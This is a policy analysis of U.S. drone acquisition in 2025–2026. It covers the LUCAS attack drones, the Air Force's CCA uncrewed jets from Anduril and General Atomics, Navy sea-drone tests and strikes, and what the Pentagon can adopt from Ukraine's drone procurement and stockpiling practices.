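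The way Central Command organized the squadron probably helped too. In September 2025 it set up a task force under its chief technology officer to get new equipment to deployed forces faster, and special operations staff in the region then built the squadron, according to the command's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). The people who wanted the drones were therefore also responsible for fielding them. A service equipping its whole force would have had to arrange training, storage and repairs at many more bases.

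Much less is known about what LUCAS has done in the war. A Central Command spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, would not say how many drones the first strikes used or how many the command had, according to DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'*. American forces fired them repeatedly in the first week, TWZ reported, and again on the night of April 6. Cooper's "hundreds", reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says 'hundreds' of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war* (2026), includes air, sea and ground drones, so it does not show how many were LUCAS. Cooper has called LUCAS indispensable, but the command has not published how many reached their targets. Even a drone that hits nothing can be useful if the enemy uses expensive missiles to shoot it down.

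The price is the main attraction. Reports range from $10,000 to $55,000, and Hawkins gave a figure of roughly $35,000 (NextGenDefense). A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, or as much as 57 LUCAS drones, but it carries a warhead of about 450 kilograms. If LUCAS carries the same payload as the FLM 136, the comparison by weight is much closer:

- Tomahawk: $2,000,000 ÷ 450 kg = about $4,400 per kilogram
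- LUCAS: $35,000 ÷ 18 kg = about $1,900 per kilogram

On these figures, if every Tomahawk gets through, LUCAS is the cheaper way to deliver explosives only if more than about 44 percent of the drones also get through. Many targets, such as radars, fuel tanks and parked aircraft, don't need a 450-kilogram warhead, and for those the price per weapon is the better comparison. But 25 small explosions on the surface may have no effect on a bunker.

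Producing LUCAS in quantity has been the slower part. Bloomberg Government reported the plan for mass production in March, more than two weeks after the first strikes, in *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Altman (2026) reports in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* that the company Machina received $9 million in November to prove that its robots could build the drones at remote locations. Building them near the front would avoid shipping finished drones across an ocean, but the engines, electronics and warheads would still have to be shipped. The contract also suggests that the Pentagon does not want to depend on SpektreWorks' production line.

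### Two makers of uncrewed jets

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program allows a fairer comparison of new and old firms, because one of each started work for the same customer at the same time. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. General Atomics, the older firm, made the Predator and Reaper drones that American forces have flown for decades.

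General Atomics flew first, in August 2025, which it counted as 15 months after the contract (GovConWire). Anduril followed at the end of October (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). Anduril fired its first air-to-air missile nearly six months before General Atomics, which fired its own in late November 2026. However, Anduril's jet carries its weapons under the wings, while General Atomics fired from an internal bay, which keeps the aircraft harder to see on radar (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Overall, the two companies have moved at about the same speed.

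Both companies started from existing designs in 2024. General Atomics adapted one from its Gambit family of drones, which share a common core. Anduril acquired its jet, which began as an aircraft for playing the enemy in pilot training, by buying Blue Force Technologies in 2023. The designs therefore took longer to develop than the time from contract to first flight suggests, as is also true of LUCAS.

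General Atomics also had the program's most visible accident, when one of its prototypes crashed shortly after takeoff in California in April 2026. The company's president blamed a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. An accident investigation on a crewed fighter would normally take much longer, because a pilot's life would be at stake. This faster return to flight is one of the advantages of uncrewed aircraft, whoever makes them.

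On June 17, 2026, the Air Force gave both companies contracts for final development and production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the awards came four months ahead of schedule and that the crash played no part in the decision. The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Rogoway gives a goal of at least 500 of the first type by 2032.

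The decision came 26 months after the prototype contracts, which is very fast for a combat aircraft. But the average of more than twelve years for major programs covers the time until units can operate the weapon, a point the CCA has not reached. At the end of July, units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada were still using test aircraft to work out how to load weapons and maintain the jets (Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*).

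The software that will fly the missions is on a later schedule than the aircraft. The Air Force buys it separately, and both jets must meet government-owned technical standards so that any approved company's software can run on either. Six companies can compete for the work over six years. Three of them (Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace) are developing their software for an initial six months, after which the Air Force will keep one or two for six more. It plans to choose the main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full license fee only if the software suits its users.

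This arrangement should keep the Air Force from becoming as dependent on a supplier as the Pentagon now is on Palantir for the Maven Smart System. It also means the first production jets will be ready about a year before the Air Force has settled on the software that makes them useful in combat.

### The price and the missing budget

The Air Force keeps the CCA's price secret. It aimed for a third of the cost of an F-35, and the program's head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, said the program was meeting or beating that target. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) puts a recent F-35A at about $82.5 million, so a third is about $27.5 million. Unless the real price is well below the target, it is above the $2 million to $20 million that the Air Force suggested in 2020 for aircraft it could accept losing.

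DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the service requested $996.5 million for fiscal 2027 to begin buying the jets. At $30 million each, that would buy at most 33. The request for the whole CCA effort, including development, is $2.58 billion. The three committee bills that the Congressional Research Service compared would provide between $2.44 billion and $2.58 billion. Lawmakers therefore broadly support the program, unlike the $54.6 billion request for other drones.

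Even so, the late budget is probably holding up production. Helfrich said in June that production money would start in fiscal 2027 and that the first lot could go ahead "as soon as we have funding appropriated." Congress had still not appropriated the money in early December. The Air Force signed the contracts four months early and may lose most or all of that time waiting for funding.

### Uncrewed boats in tests and in combat

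The Navy's small boats have had more early problems. BlackSea Technologies of Maryland makes the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, which is about 16 feet long, and Saronic of Texas makes the 24-foot Corsair. Reuters reported that by August 2025 the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. Late that year the Navy disclosed a production agreement with Saronic worth up to $392 million.

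The same Reuters report described two accidents in Navy tests. In July 2025, off California, a software fault left one uncrewed boat motionless. A second boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the sea. One of the boats came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water but was rescued.

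People familiar with the tests told Reuters that human error and software failures had both contributed, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and other suppliers' autonomy software. DIU then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its software. BlackSea declined to comment, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a repeated exchange between operators and industry.

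These accidents show how hard it is to combine products from several companies. They do not show that start-ups are careless, because L3Harris is a large, established contractor. A boat that works properly with its maker's software may behave differently when another company's software controls it, and neither company can find the fault by testing separately. The CCA's common standards should reduce this problem for aircraft, but the Air Force has not yet run the final software on both jets in service.

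In July 2026, about a year after the collision, three Corsairs struck Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base in the first American combat use of sea drones, according to Naval Today's *US sea drones hit Iran's Bandar Abbas Naval Base* (2026). In *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*, Barrett (2026) identifies the target as a facility for maintaining submarines and ships. Scorpion Strike, the unit that operates LUCAS, carried out the attack (CENTCOM, 2026). Ukraine had begun attacking a Russian naval base with uncrewed boats nearly four years earlier.

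The strike is good evidence that the boats can reach a defended port and hit something there. It is weaker evidence about the problem in California, because three boats heading for a fixed building have less to coordinate than a large group that has to patrol together and avoid collisions. The account of the damage comes from Central Command, which released video of the attack. In August the command announced a second unit, Task Force Falcon Strike, to bring partner countries into its attack-drone operations in the air, on the surface and underwater, but it had only begun inviting them.

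### Reported failures of Anduril's systems

Anduril has had the most scrutiny of the new firms because it sells so many kinds of weapon. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported a series of failures:

- In a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped responding to commands and sat idle in the water.
- That summer a mechanical problem damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed jet during a ground test.
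- In August a test of its Anvil counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.
- In Ukraine, some of its Altius attack drones crashed or missed their targets, and front-line soldiers stopped using them in 2024.

Anduril answered that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that these did not reveal basic flaws in its technology. The reply is convincing for the engine damage, which happened on the ground. The jet flew a few months later, and Anduril won a production contract for it the following June. General Atomics also won a production contract, despite losing an entire aircraft.

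The reply is less convincing for the Altius, because soldiers found those problems in combat, after delivery. Russian jamming was probably much stronger than anything the drones had faced in American tests. The Pentagon nevertheless chose a version of the Altius for Replicator. Anduril may have fixed the faults since, but outsiders can't know without results from a realistic trial.

### Private money before the first order

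In a conventional program, the Pentagon pays a company to design a weapon, often by reimbursing its costs and adding a fee. The company has little reason to begin before it has a contract, and little to lose if the design takes longer than planned. Firms such as Anduril and Saronic prefer to develop a product with investors' money and then sell it at a set price. Saronic raised $600 million in February 2025 at a valuation of $4 billion, and Anduril raised $2.5 billion that June at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Investors accepted those valuations because they expected much larger contracts than either company had at the time.

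Anduril began building its Ohio factory in early 2025, more than a year before the CCA production order, according to Air Data News. It finished the first jet there on July 27, 2026, after 126 days, so work on the jet must have started around March 23, twelve weeks before the Air Force awarded the contract. A company that waited for the award would have finished its first aircraft in late October at the earliest, and only if it already had a factory.

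General Atomics did something similar. Its president said after the award that manufacturing was "already well underway." An old company can take the same risk if it has the cash and expects to win, so willingness to spend early seems to matter more than a firm's age.

Northrop Grumman paid for its own CCA design after missing out on a prototype contract, and the Air Force did not select it (Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Northrop's shareholders bore the cost of an aircraft that taxpayers might have paid for in a conventional program. For the government, this is the best argument for private financing.

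The government still carries some of the risk. Starting in 2024, the Air Force paid for part of the work on both winning jets, and the Pentagon supplied the Shahed that SpektreWorks copied. A company that has spent its investors' money needs sales soon, so it has a reason to promise early delivery and play down bad test results. When the Pentagon orders a product before testing it thoroughly, the troops who use it take on the risk that investors carried during development.

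Anduril designed its production line for up to 150 jets a year, while the Air Force has committed to a goal of just over 150 from both companies by the end of the decade. Even 500 jets by 2032 would average only about 83 a year from 2027 on, split between the two makers. Anduril can use the remaining capacity for other products or foreign sales. If those don't come, its investors will want higher prices or more American orders, and the company can cite its jobs in Ohio when it asks Congress for either. The older prime contractors have defended their programs this way for decades.

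### The deliveries to Central Command

The Pentagon's drone office sent Central Command more than 25,000 systems in 2026, for about $782 million. Only about 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were vessels. The rest were counter-drone systems. In its November announcement, which Seapower Magazine reproduced, the Pentagon presented the deliveries as a break with programs that spend years in development.

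The attack drones were probably a small part of the cost as well as of the count. If all 1,300 were LUCAS drones, they would have cost about $46 million at Hawkins' price or $72 million at the highest reported price, between 6 and 9 percent of the money. Most of the other $710 million or more must have gone to the counter-drone systems and the vessels, but the announcement gives no prices for either. A "counter-drone system" can be anything from a jammer that a soldier carries to a radar or an interceptor, so 24,000 of them could be a very large defense or mostly small items.

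The announcement also does not name any manufacturers. Some of the attack drones may not be LUCAS, and the vessels include reconnaissance craft as well as ones that carry explosives. The total therefore does not show whether new companies delivered more than established ones. It also counts all delivered equipment, whether or not anyone has used it.

Delivering 1,300 attack drones is still an achievement for a weapon that American forces did not have in the region before late 2025, but the number is small relative to the scale of the war. American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month alone. Even if every drone delivered during the year had destroyed a separate target, they would have accounted for at most a tenth of that month's total. Central Command's supply for the year would last nine days at the rate Russia launched Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, about 148 a day.

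## How much of Ukraine's method the United States can use

People who have closely studied the war in Ukraine disagree about what the United States should learn from it. Some think cheap drones in huge numbers have permanently changed land war. Others think Ukraine relies on them partly because it lacks the artillery and aircraft that the United States has. A third group thinks how quickly an army can modify its drones matters more than any particular drone.

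### The debate over Ukraine's lessons

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister from 2019 to 2020, makes the broadest case for change. He argues that Western armies expect to win control of the air and then move freely on the ground. In Ukraine, small drones flying just above the ground can watch and attack even a side that controls the higher altitudes. Troops who gather for an assault usually take losses before they reach the enemy. He writes that drone units cause most enemy casualties with 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel. He doesn't say how many drones the United States should buy, but his argument suggests very large numbers. Michael Horowitz's argument does too. In *Autonomous Ukraine*, a CFR podcast episode, Horowitz says the war has opened an "era of mass in warfare" with millions of drones.

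Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, argues against relying on drones in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*. He accepts that drones cause most Russian losses, but argues that Russia would counter them much more easily if minefields, artillery and missiles did not first slow its forces and make them spread out. Many Ukrainian commanders still prize artillery and antitank missiles when they can get them, because these respond faster and destroy vehicles more reliably than drones. Russia also has the world's best defenses against drones. Bronk would use drones mainly to help aircraft get past air defenses, so that the aircraft can destroy vehicles, depots and command posts with guided bombs costing $20,000 to $30,000.

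In 2025, Bronk cited Ukraine's slow loss of ground as evidence, but that evidence is weaker now. Horowitz and two colleagues report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely because it had expanded its drone operations. Bronk's point about minefields and artillery still holds, because the share of casualties caused by drones does not show what drones would achieve alone.

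The war with Iran provides evidence for both sides. American forces struck 13,000 targets in a month without FPV drones in the numbers Ukraine uses, but Iranian drones hit bases and infrastructure behind advanced air defenses. Bronk's argument about how much to spend on small attack drones is persuasive for a country with a large air force. He and Zagorodnyuk agree that armies urgently need defenses against these drones.

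Colonel Rachael Hoagland, an Army acquisition officer who spent seven months in Ukraine, is more interested in how fast drones change. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she argues that neither side keeps a technical lead for long, so copying Ukraine's drones would give the Pentagon outdated designs. She says the Pentagon should measure how quickly it changes equipment in response to lessons from the front. Hoagland also wants mass production, on which she and Bronk would disagree. But her argument about speed holds whichever of them is right, because an army with 50,000 drones needs to update them as much as an army with 5 million.

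### Practices the Pentagon can copy

The cheapest practice to copy is Ukrainian manufacturers' use of QR codes on their drones. A soldier with a problem can scan the code to reach the manufacturer's support team at any hour. Hoagland wants every American contract to require this at the manufacturer's expense, though companies would probably add the cost to their prices.

Units can report a fault more easily than they can fix it. Most Army brigades have innovation teams, she writes, but strict rules and limits on technical data stop them from modifying equipment that belongs to a program of record. Zagorodnyuk similarly complains that American contractors often control the software and repair data. The Pentagon can demand rights to both when it buys a new drone, but getting them for equipment it already owns will be harder.

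Open software would let a unit combine one company's drone with another's radio or guidance program. Ukraine's marketplace has a tool for choosing a drone's configuration before ordering, according to Euromaidan Press' *1.2 million weapons in a year*. In August 2026, the Pentagon started inviting companies to offer separate software and components. The companies still have to agree on common standards and test their products together, as the Navy's boat collision off California showed.

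The Gauntlets already reward companies for results, with new orders about every six months. Ukraine also rewards the units that use the drones. Hassid, in *Brave1 and the Institutional Disruption of Defense Procurement*, writes that Ukraine combined three things: units choose what to buy, a central body checks the products, and verified results bring a unit more money. The Pentagon does the central checking but gives units little money to make their own purchases. Hassid cautions that Ukraine had no parallel centralized system to compare against. Ukraine's success may also owe a lot to foreign money and a strong civilian technology industry.

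### The online drone marketplace

The closest American copy of Ukraine's method is the Army's online drone store, the Unmanned Aircraft Systems Marketplace. The Army developed it with Amazon's cloud business and opened it on March 24, 2026, according to the Army's *US Army launches online marketplace to revolutionize drone acquisition* (2026). Buyers can compare drones by price, range and how freely they may repair them, GovCon Wire reported. In August the Pentagon combined the marketplace with a store for counter-drone equipment on one website for the whole department. Army inspectors take each company's drone apart and check its cybersecurity before clearing it for sale, according to Winkler's *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality* (2026).

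Sales had passed $750 million by mid-August, or about $160 million a month. In October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, put the total at $800 million "in four months" (Nieberg, 2026, *In first public speech, acting Army Secretary promotes Amazon-like drone marketplace*). If that total was current, sales had dropped to $25 million a month or less. But Telle may have been repeating an older figure, since four months from the launch would end in July.

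The sales total appears to counter Hoagland's warning that such sites would be "empty storefronts" until units had money to spend. CSIS had explained the problem in a 2025 report on Ukraine's reforms: American combat units receive money for pay and operations, while the services and the Secretary's office buy the weapons.

Some of the marketplace's customers are the same central offices that bought drones before. In March the Army's drone project office ordered P550 reconnaissance drones from AeroVironment under the marketplace's standing agreement, according to UAS Magazine's *Army awards AeroVironment production contract for long-range reconnaissance drone systems*. Singsit (2026) reports in *AeroVironment to deliver 82 P550 eVTOL UAS in $117.3m US Army deal* that the Army ordered 82 P550 systems in July for $117.3 million, or $1.4 million each. If that order also went through the marketplace,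 it accounts for about 15 percent of all sales. To show how much choice soldiers have gained, the Army would need to separate units' orders from those of program offices.

Telle said that a soldier's order "arrives in days." His claim is hard to compare with Ukraine's average of eight days for items in stock, because the public sales figures do not include an average delivery time or a count of drones. UAS Magazine reports that the buying process was cut "from months to days," but a factory may still need months to build the drones. Ukraine's store offered 1,181 products from 300 domestic makers after its first year.

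Other countries have shown interest in the Army's drone marketplace. In October, eight more signed statements of intent, which are not orders, bringing the total to 33 (Bernstein, 2026, *US Army expands drone marketplace to 33 nations*). The counter-drone store may soon give a better idea of demand. Its first four purchases came to only $13 million, Air University reported, but in September the Army awarded counter-drone contracts worth more than $4 billion, which could grow to $7 billion (Williams, 2026, *Army awards counterdrone contracts worth more than $4B*).

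### What depends on being at war

Ukraine's greatest advantage is daily evidence from combat. It averages about 6,000 verified drone hits a day in 2026, more in eight hours than the number of flights in the whole second Gauntlet.

Hoagland suggests military contests as a peacetime substitute, with the winners' units receiving money for drones. Her list of qualifying events includes the Marine Corps Marathon, which would provide no information about drones. Her proposal for squads to jam and destroy one another's drones is much better, though Americans would still be competing against each other. The Pentagon can get closer to combat evidence by buying from companies that supply Ukraine. One of them, F-Drones, is setting up a production line in Ohio.

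Ukraine's workshops are also close to the fighting. Zagorodnyuk thinks contact with users matters more than physical distance. That is right for software, because an engineer in California can send an update to any unit with a secure connection. Distance still matters for hardware such as a new antenna, which a Ukrainian company can send to the front by road but an American company may have to send across an ocean.

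Wartime law also helped. In 2023 Ukraine created a separate drone budget outside the defense ministry's normal purchasing, and almost 700 frontline units can now buy directly from companies, according to CSIS. Parliament also exempted drones and their parts from customs duty and value-added tax. Hoagland says that almost none of her plan for the United States needs new law, because the Pentagon already has flexible contracts and purchase cards. That is true of the contracts, but only Congress can provide the dedicated appropriation she wants for a recurring drone fund in every battalion.

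Emergency powers did not remove all of Ukraine's paperwork, either. Hassid writes that changing an antenna could force a manufacturer to register the drone again. The United States could avoid that mistake by approving a range of radios and antennas in advance.

Tolerance of failure is harder to copy. Ukraine accepts that most of its cheap drones never reach their targets, because the alternative may be losing a position. In peacetime, an officer who lets soldiers modify an armed drone risks someone being injured now for a benefit that may never come. Bronk expects peacetime safety rules to keep Western forces well behind Ukraine. Hoagland would let commanders accept more of the risk and have engineers check each change before others adopt it.

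The Pentagon could tolerate more failures if it kept its early orders small. At $5,000 each, fifty drones that fail a test cost $250,000, a tiny fraction of what the Army spent on its IVAS headsets.

### Pacific distances

Most fighting in Ukraine takes place along a land front, where a drone pilot can hide a few kilometers from the enemy. In a war over Taiwan, many American forces would start hundreds or thousands of kilometers from the fighting.

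| Drone | Approximate reach | Possible use in a war over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 10–20 km | Defending a beach or town from the same island |
| Ukrainian mid-range strike drone | 30–300 km | Crossing the Taiwan Strait, about 130 km wide at its narrowest |
| LUCAS | 800 km | Flying from Okinawa to Taiwan, about 600 km |

None of these could reach Taiwan from Guam, the nearest large base on American soil, which is about 2,700 kilometers away. Troops already on Taiwan could use FPV drones against landing craft near the beach but not against ships in the middle of the strait.

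Those troops would need their drones before the war began, because an enemy would attack the ships and aircraft bringing more. Ukraine can deliver replacements for outdated drones by road, but a garrison on a blockaded island would have to fight with whatever it had stored.

A boat or larger aircraft can carry short-range drones closer to the target. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukrainian sea drones have launched small aerial drones and threatened Russian coastal radars. Satellite links can also let a pilot control a long-range drone from far away with live video. According to Zagorodnyuk, Russia used Starlink for this until Ukraine restricted its access in February 2026. An army that relies on a link controlled by another organization can lose it suddenly, as Russia did.

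### The stockpile problem

Colonel Dustin Thomas commands the Pentagon unit that manages the list of approved drones. In Breaking Defense's *In the rush to buy drones, make sure not to stockpile obsolescence* (2026), he imagines the Pentagon storing 100,000 drones that cost $1,000 each. After troops have used 30,000, the enemy finds a countermeasure that defeats the rest. The Pentagon has then paid about $3,300 for each useful drone.

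How long a drone can safely stay in storage depends on three times:

- Age at use = delivery time + storage time
- The drone is useful only if its age at use is less than the design's effective life
- Longest storage = effective life − delivery time

The Pentagon planned to receive the last drones from its first Gauntlet order five months after placing it. The table uses the same delivery time for a hypothetical reserve of 100,000 drones. To keep the whole reserve useful, the Pentagon would have to replace each drone within its maximum storage time.

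| Assumed effective life | Longest storage | Replacements needed each month | Yearly cost at $5,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 100,000 | $6 billion |
| 12 months | 7 months | About 14,300 | About $860 million |
| 24 months | 19 months | About 5,300 | About $320 million |

Doubling a design's life from six months to twelve would extend the time a drone can stay in storage from one month to seven, because five months have already passed when it arrives. If delivery took two months instead of five, a drone with a six-month design life could stay in storage for four months, and the reserve would need 25,000 replacements a month instead of 100,000.

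Companies delivered about 3,900 drones a month to the Drone Dominance Program in the summer of 2026, too few even for the 24-month case. A reserve of 100,000 drones would last about eleven days at the rate Ukraine was using them in October 2025, which was about 9,000 a day.

Units could use some of the old drones for training, because pilots can still learn to fly on models that the enemy can jam. If drones had a 12-month life, the reserve would release about 171,000 a year for training, somewhat fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Metz said proper training would use. If they had a six-month life, it would release 1.2 million a year, probably far more than units could fly.

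Evidence from Ukraine suggests that the shorter lives are more realistic for radio-controlled FPV drones. Hoagland writes that manufacturers there revise their hardware three or four times a year. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that most of the drones Ukraine would build in 2025 were models that had not existed a year before. But a new model does not make the old one useless, and designs age quickly in Ukraine because Russia faces them every day. An American drone that China has never seen might stay useful for longer, or it might fail on the first day against a jammer the Pentagon did not know about.

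Replacing the whole drone is often unnecessary. Hassid notes that the part that ages quickly is the control link, not the airframe. Suppose, for illustration, that a radio stays useful for six months and the rest of the drone for 24:

- **Fixed radio:** the whole drone lasts six months, so troops can store it for one month.
- **Software update:** new software moves the radio to frequencies the enemy does not jam and doubles its life to 12 months. Troops can store the drone for seven months.
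- **Replaceable radio:** troops can store the drone for 19 months if they keep changing the radio. If new radios take two months to arrive, each one gives four months of storage, so the drone needs five changes. At an assumed $300 each, they cost $1,500, or 30 percent of the price of a new drone.

The Pentagon could save most of that money by waiting to buy the radios until a war looked likely, but then the drones would be unusable for the first two months. A software update works only if the radio's hardware can use the new frequencies. In either case, somebody has to unpack and update thousands of drones and replace batteries that have worn out in storage.

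Thomas would store components and keep flexible factories ready instead of stockpiling finished drones. He points to RIMPAC 2026, a naval exercise in which participants made drones in the region where they would use them. Local production would suit the Pacific, where deliveries may stop once a war starts. But Hoagland warns that no company will build a production line just in the hope of an order, so the Pentagon would have to pay to keep some lines running. It could start by storing motors, which age slowly and are hard to find outside China, and buy the radios last.

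### Training, doctrine and repairs

Buying current drones achieves little if units do not know how to use them. In Hedgehog, a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, a small Ukrainian-led team with about 30 drones simulated the destruction of two battalions in a day, according to Hoagland. The simulated losses suggest that the battalions had not learned to hide from drones or fight them, though losses in battle might differ.

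Drone pilots have to learn to survive as well as fly. In 2024 Russia set up the Rubicon center, which specializes in drone warfare. Bronk reports that Russian forces have concentrated on finding Ukrainian pilots' hiding places and attacking them with artillery, bombs and drones, and that pilot casualties rose through the spring and summer of 2025. A course on a quiet airfield can teach steering, but pilots also need to practice moving their antennas, keeping transmissions short and working under fire.

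American units also need to practice against jamming. Strong jamming can disrupt civilian phones and aircraft navigation, so they can do this only at certain places and times. Little public information is available on how often ordinary units train this way. Without this practice, soldiers may first discover in combat how their drones behave under jamming.

Doctrine, the military's agreed way of fighting, also has to change. If a squad of nine assigns two soldiers to drones, it has seven left for its other work, and someone has to decide who carries the batteries and who may fly when friendly helicopters are nearby. In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons in American training and doctrine. General Marks of DAWG told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that Russia had built Rubicon outside its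 conventional doctrine, and that the advantage would go to forces that organized around the new technology.

Repairs and training become harder as units choose from more drone models. Each model may need its own controllers, batteries and spare parts, and a soldier who transfers to another unit may have to learn a different drone. Ukrainian units handle repairs by running their own workshops and keeping their own stocks of components. American units would need similar workshops and permission to use them. Until they have both, a brigade may do better with a few models it can repair than with a wide choice from the marketplace.

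The Pentagon hopes competitions will speed up learning. In September 2026 it handed its "Top Drone" contest to the U.S. National Drone Association, a nonprofit founded by Marine veterans (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions*). Pilots in the association's contests fly under electronic warfare, clear rooms and attack moving targets. The association planned its first overseas event for Germany in November and invited Ukrainian special operators, who could show American teams what works in combat.

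These contests can spread good tactics and identify talented pilots, but the teams that enter are unlikely to be typical. The association's first large event, in 2025, included Army Rangers, Navy SEALs and the Marines' Attack Drone Team. The association plans to report Top Drone scores privately to senior leaders, which may encourage units to be honest about their weaknesses but will give Congress and the public little evidence of how well units perform. The Pentagon would have to test ordinary squads chosen at random to find out whether the wider force can use the drones being bought for it.
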